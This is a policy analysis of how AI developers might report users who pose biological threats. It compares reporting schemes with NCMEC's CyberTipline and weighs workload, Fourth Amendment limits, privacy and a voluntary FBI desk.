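| Design | Who reports | What they report | Recipient | Compulsory? | Can classified information flow back? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure, 2024 proposal | Developers, government testers, outside researchers | Dangerous abilities of models | A coordinator in the US government | Partly | Not a main purpose | Mainly the government |
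| AI-ISAC, in development | AI developers and other companies | Cyber threats linked to AI | A centre led by Homeland Security | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle, running since July 2026 | Companies and agencies | Software flaws | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | No | Unclear | Federal agencies run it, and companies contribute their own work |
| White House task force system, in development | AI developers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks | Undecided | Officials say so, but no new law requires it | Undecided | Undecided |
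| AI Threat Fusion Center, 2026 proposal | AI developers and intelligence agencies | Suspicious patterns, risky prompts, abilities of models | A joint centre | No | Yes | Companies and government |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Threats, vulnerabilities, abilities of models | Other members | No | No | Members |
| CyberTipline | Online services | Apparent child sexual abuse | NCMEC | Yes | No | Mostly federal grants, plus donations |

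Only the CyberTipline routinely refers identified suspects to the police, so it is the obvious model for any central channel for reporting biological threats.

### How well the CyberTipline works

In 2024 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed dozens of people who send, sort or investigate CyberTipline reports. Police had too many reports, but their deeper problem was deciding which to investigate first. For example, two reports might each describe a man who uploaded a single illegal image. Investigating one might lead nowhere, while investigating the other might reveal that the man is abusing a child, but an officer could not tell from the reports which to investigate first.

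The researchers traced this to several causes. Many companies sent reports that left out details police needed. NCMEC struggled to compete with technology companies for engineers, so it was slow to improve the software that could link and rank reports. Legal limits on opening files also slowed investigators. According to estimates in the study, roughly 5% to 8% of US reports lead to an arrest. That figure understates the system's value, since a report can help police find a victim without an arrest, but it suggests how much sorting the police have to do.

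In 2023 NCMEC marked about 64,000 of its 36 million reports as urgent, or roughly one in 570. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began letting companies combine reports about the same viral image. The 2024 reports covered about 29 million separate incidents. Some of the remaining fall probably came from wider use of encryption, which stops companies from seeing abuse, so the lower figure isn't evidence that abuse declined.

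Congress has since lengthened the preservation period to give overloaded police more time to ask for evidence, but companies can still send reports that contain little information. NCMEC received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it collected for training models. Amazon gave so little information about where the images came from that investigators could do almost nothing with its reports.

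### A CyberTipline for biological threats

A channel for biological threats would receive far fewer reports, but each would take longer to assess. If 20 companies each reported 1,000 users a year and a specialist needed four hours to judge each case, the 20,000 reports would take 80,000 hours, the full-time work of about 47 specialists. If the companies sent the reports straight to the FBI's 56 weapons coordinators, each coordinator would receive about 357 a year, or more than one every working day.

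If the clearing house could dismiss 90% of the reports after half an hour each, the first reading would take 10,000 hours and the remaining 2,000 cases would take 8,000, so about 11 specialists could do the work. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that a clearing house would be useful mainly for sorting reports, since forwarding them all would only shift the backlog to the FBI.

Biological threats are harder to sort than known abuse images, because a question about a virus has no digital fingerprint to match. A user can phrase it in many ways or split it between accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warned that automated filters can block many legitimate scientific questions. If developers used those filters to decide whom to report, the same errors would send innocent people's names to the government.

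The law would also need a different trigger. The CyberTipline duty begins when a company knows of facts that point to an apparent crime. Federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt or threaten to do so, but asking how a virus spreads is not a crime under that law. A duty with the same trigger might cover a man who says he is making a toxin to kill someone, but it would not cover a skilled researcher who hides his identity and never mentions a weapon. If Congress lowered the trigger to "suspicious" questions, companies would report more researchers of that kind, but they would also report a great many students.

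Fines would push companies towards the lower standard anyway. Suppose a company expects a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 million fine if it doesn't report a user. Not reporting then costs $1,000 on average, much more than an hour of a reviewer's time, so any company in this position will report the user. Banks, which must report suspicious transactions, already behave this way. They and other financial firms file more than four million reports a year.

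Even a perfect law would miss someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because nobody is in a position to report them.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a developer scans conversations for its own reasons and gives the police what it finds, courts will usually accept the evidence. If the government requires the scan, the developer may be acting as the government's agent, and the scan could count as a search without a warrant. A judge might then exclude the evidence at trial, even if the defendant was planning an attack.

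The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search if the government strongly encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol in some cases and allowed them to in others. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and claimed a right to the results.

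*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied similar reasoning to the CyberTipline. AOL's software had flagged an email because one of its four attached images matched a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. A federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC was a government body, or at least the government's agent, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. Ackerman's conviction survived because the courts later decided that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

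If Congress created a clearing house for reports of biological threats and gave it special powers, a court could treat it as part of the government, even if a non-profit ran it. Its analysts could read messages that the developer's staff had already read, but they might need a warrant for the rest. Appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when a company's software has matched it to a known image but no employee has looked at it. The argument for allowing this is weaker for chats, because using a classifier to infer someone's intentions is much less reliable than matching two copies of an image. Developers should therefore record which messages a person has read, whichever agency they report to.

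A duty to report without a duty to search is meant to avoid the problem. It works in four steps:

1. The company decides for itself whether to monitor its users, and how.
2. The duty begins only once the company knows of facts that meet the legal test.
3. The company reports what it has already seen.
4. Investigators get a warrant if they want more.

Appeals courts have generally accepted this arrangement for child-abuse reports and refused to treat companies as government agents just because they must report what they find. These rulings partly address the concern of Sean Zadig of Yahoo that compulsory reporting could turn companies' investigations into unconstitutional searches. But the arrangement could fail in court if the government pressed companies to search. Defence lawyers would have a much stronger argument that companies were acting as government agents if a law protected only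 the companies that scan, or if there were an official list of phrases to search for.

Mandatory reporting also discourages monitoring, since a company that stops monitoring its users has nothing to report. This effect may be weaker for AI developers than for other online services, because AI developers also monitor users to stop misuse of their own models. But a fine for failing to report would still give them a new reason to monitor less.

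Tim Marple has used a comparison with banks to argue for compulsory reports about violence, but it raises the same question. Banks have to monitor transactions as well as report them. Congress can require this because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a bank's records of their accounts. Congress could require AI companies to search chatbot histories if courts took the same view of them, but could not safely do so if courts gave chats the protection that many give email.

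### The argument over compulsory reports

Opponents of compulsory reporting worry about privacy even where the law doesn't require scanning. People ask chatbots about illnesses, fears and half-formed ideas, and a central database would collect the ones that an overcautious reviewer mistook for threats. An innocent user might never find out about the report and so couldn't correct it. Later governments could also require reports on new subjects, as Congress did when it extended the CyberTipline to trafficking and enticement.

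In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* makes the related objection that a reporting-first approach raises constitutional and privacy concerns while neglecting companies' earlier decisions about chatbot design. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a toxin protects the public without anyone reading the user's messages. But a refusal doesn't protect the victim of a user who already has the toxin, so better design can reduce referrals but not replace them.

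Supporters can reply that the duty would apply only to conversations a company has already flagged and read, so the extra loss of privacy is smaller than it may seem. OpenAI reported none of the hundreds of users who asked about poisons and biological weapons, and outsiders can't tell whether that was the right decision. With a shared legal standard, whether a user is reported would depend less on which company's chatbot they used. The standard would also give companies less reason to stay quiet about cases that make their products look dangerous.

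Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a debate about a federal database of AI incidents. Thierer, a critic, said that disclosure mandates can backfire and produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific abilities, and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie, of the non-profit Future Society, answered that a well-designed system lowers that risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. A record of prompt reports would help them do so.

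The supporters' case is convincing for a user who states an intention to kill and has taken a practical step, such as buying materials. Few innocent people would fit that description, and failing to report a real threat could lead to many deaths. The case is much weaker for unexplained scientific questions, because companies can't reliably tell which of the users asking them are dangerous. The CyberTipline's experience suggests that police would receive many reports they couldn't rank.

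### A voluntary desk and other narrow options

Congress could instead fund a small specialist desk at the FBI or a health agency and let developers choose what to send it. At $250,000 each, 11 specialists would cost less than $3 million a year. The desk could publish a standard form, answer calls at night and tell companies which reports had been useful, all without a reporting mandate.

Companies would need legal protection to report threats to a central body. The 2015 cyber information-sharing law offers a model. Congress wrote it after asking interested parties about the need for such protection, according to the Congressional Research Service. A central desk for biological threats would also need an exception to the Stored Communications Act, like the one for reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, so that developers could send it a user's messages before there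 is an emergency.

Companies may speak less openly to a central body that offers no liability protection. When the Department of Homeland Security revived a council where infrastructure companies discuss threats, it dropped the liability protection that the previous council had offered. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the health industry's security chief, Errol Weiss, said that companies had relied on that protection to speak candidly about their vulnerabilities. Protection that Congress renews for only a few months at a time, as it has done with the 2015 law's, would be little better than none.

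Users need protection from the desk as well. Congress could limit reports to messages that a trained reviewer has read, bar other agencies from using the reports for unrelated purposes such as immigration enforcement, and require the desk to delete a report after two years if no investigation follows. An independent inspector could read a sample of reports each year and publish the share that should not have been sent.

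The main weakness of a voluntary desk is that companies can ignore it. Congress could partly address this by making companies publish how many cases they referred and what test they used, as Canada's Bill C-34 would. Once the desk had shown that it could open reports on time, Congress could also require companies to report the clearest cases, those with stated intent and a practical step.

Another option is to require firms that sell DNA, instead of AI developers, to report threats, since an order for a dangerous sequence is better evidence of a threat than a question to a chatbot. Developers could help these firms screen orders by telling them how people are using AI to evade screening, as the Frontier Model Forum suggested. A rule for DNA sellers would miss plots that don't require buying DNA, including many poisonings with common chemicals, so developers would still need somewhere to report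 threats.
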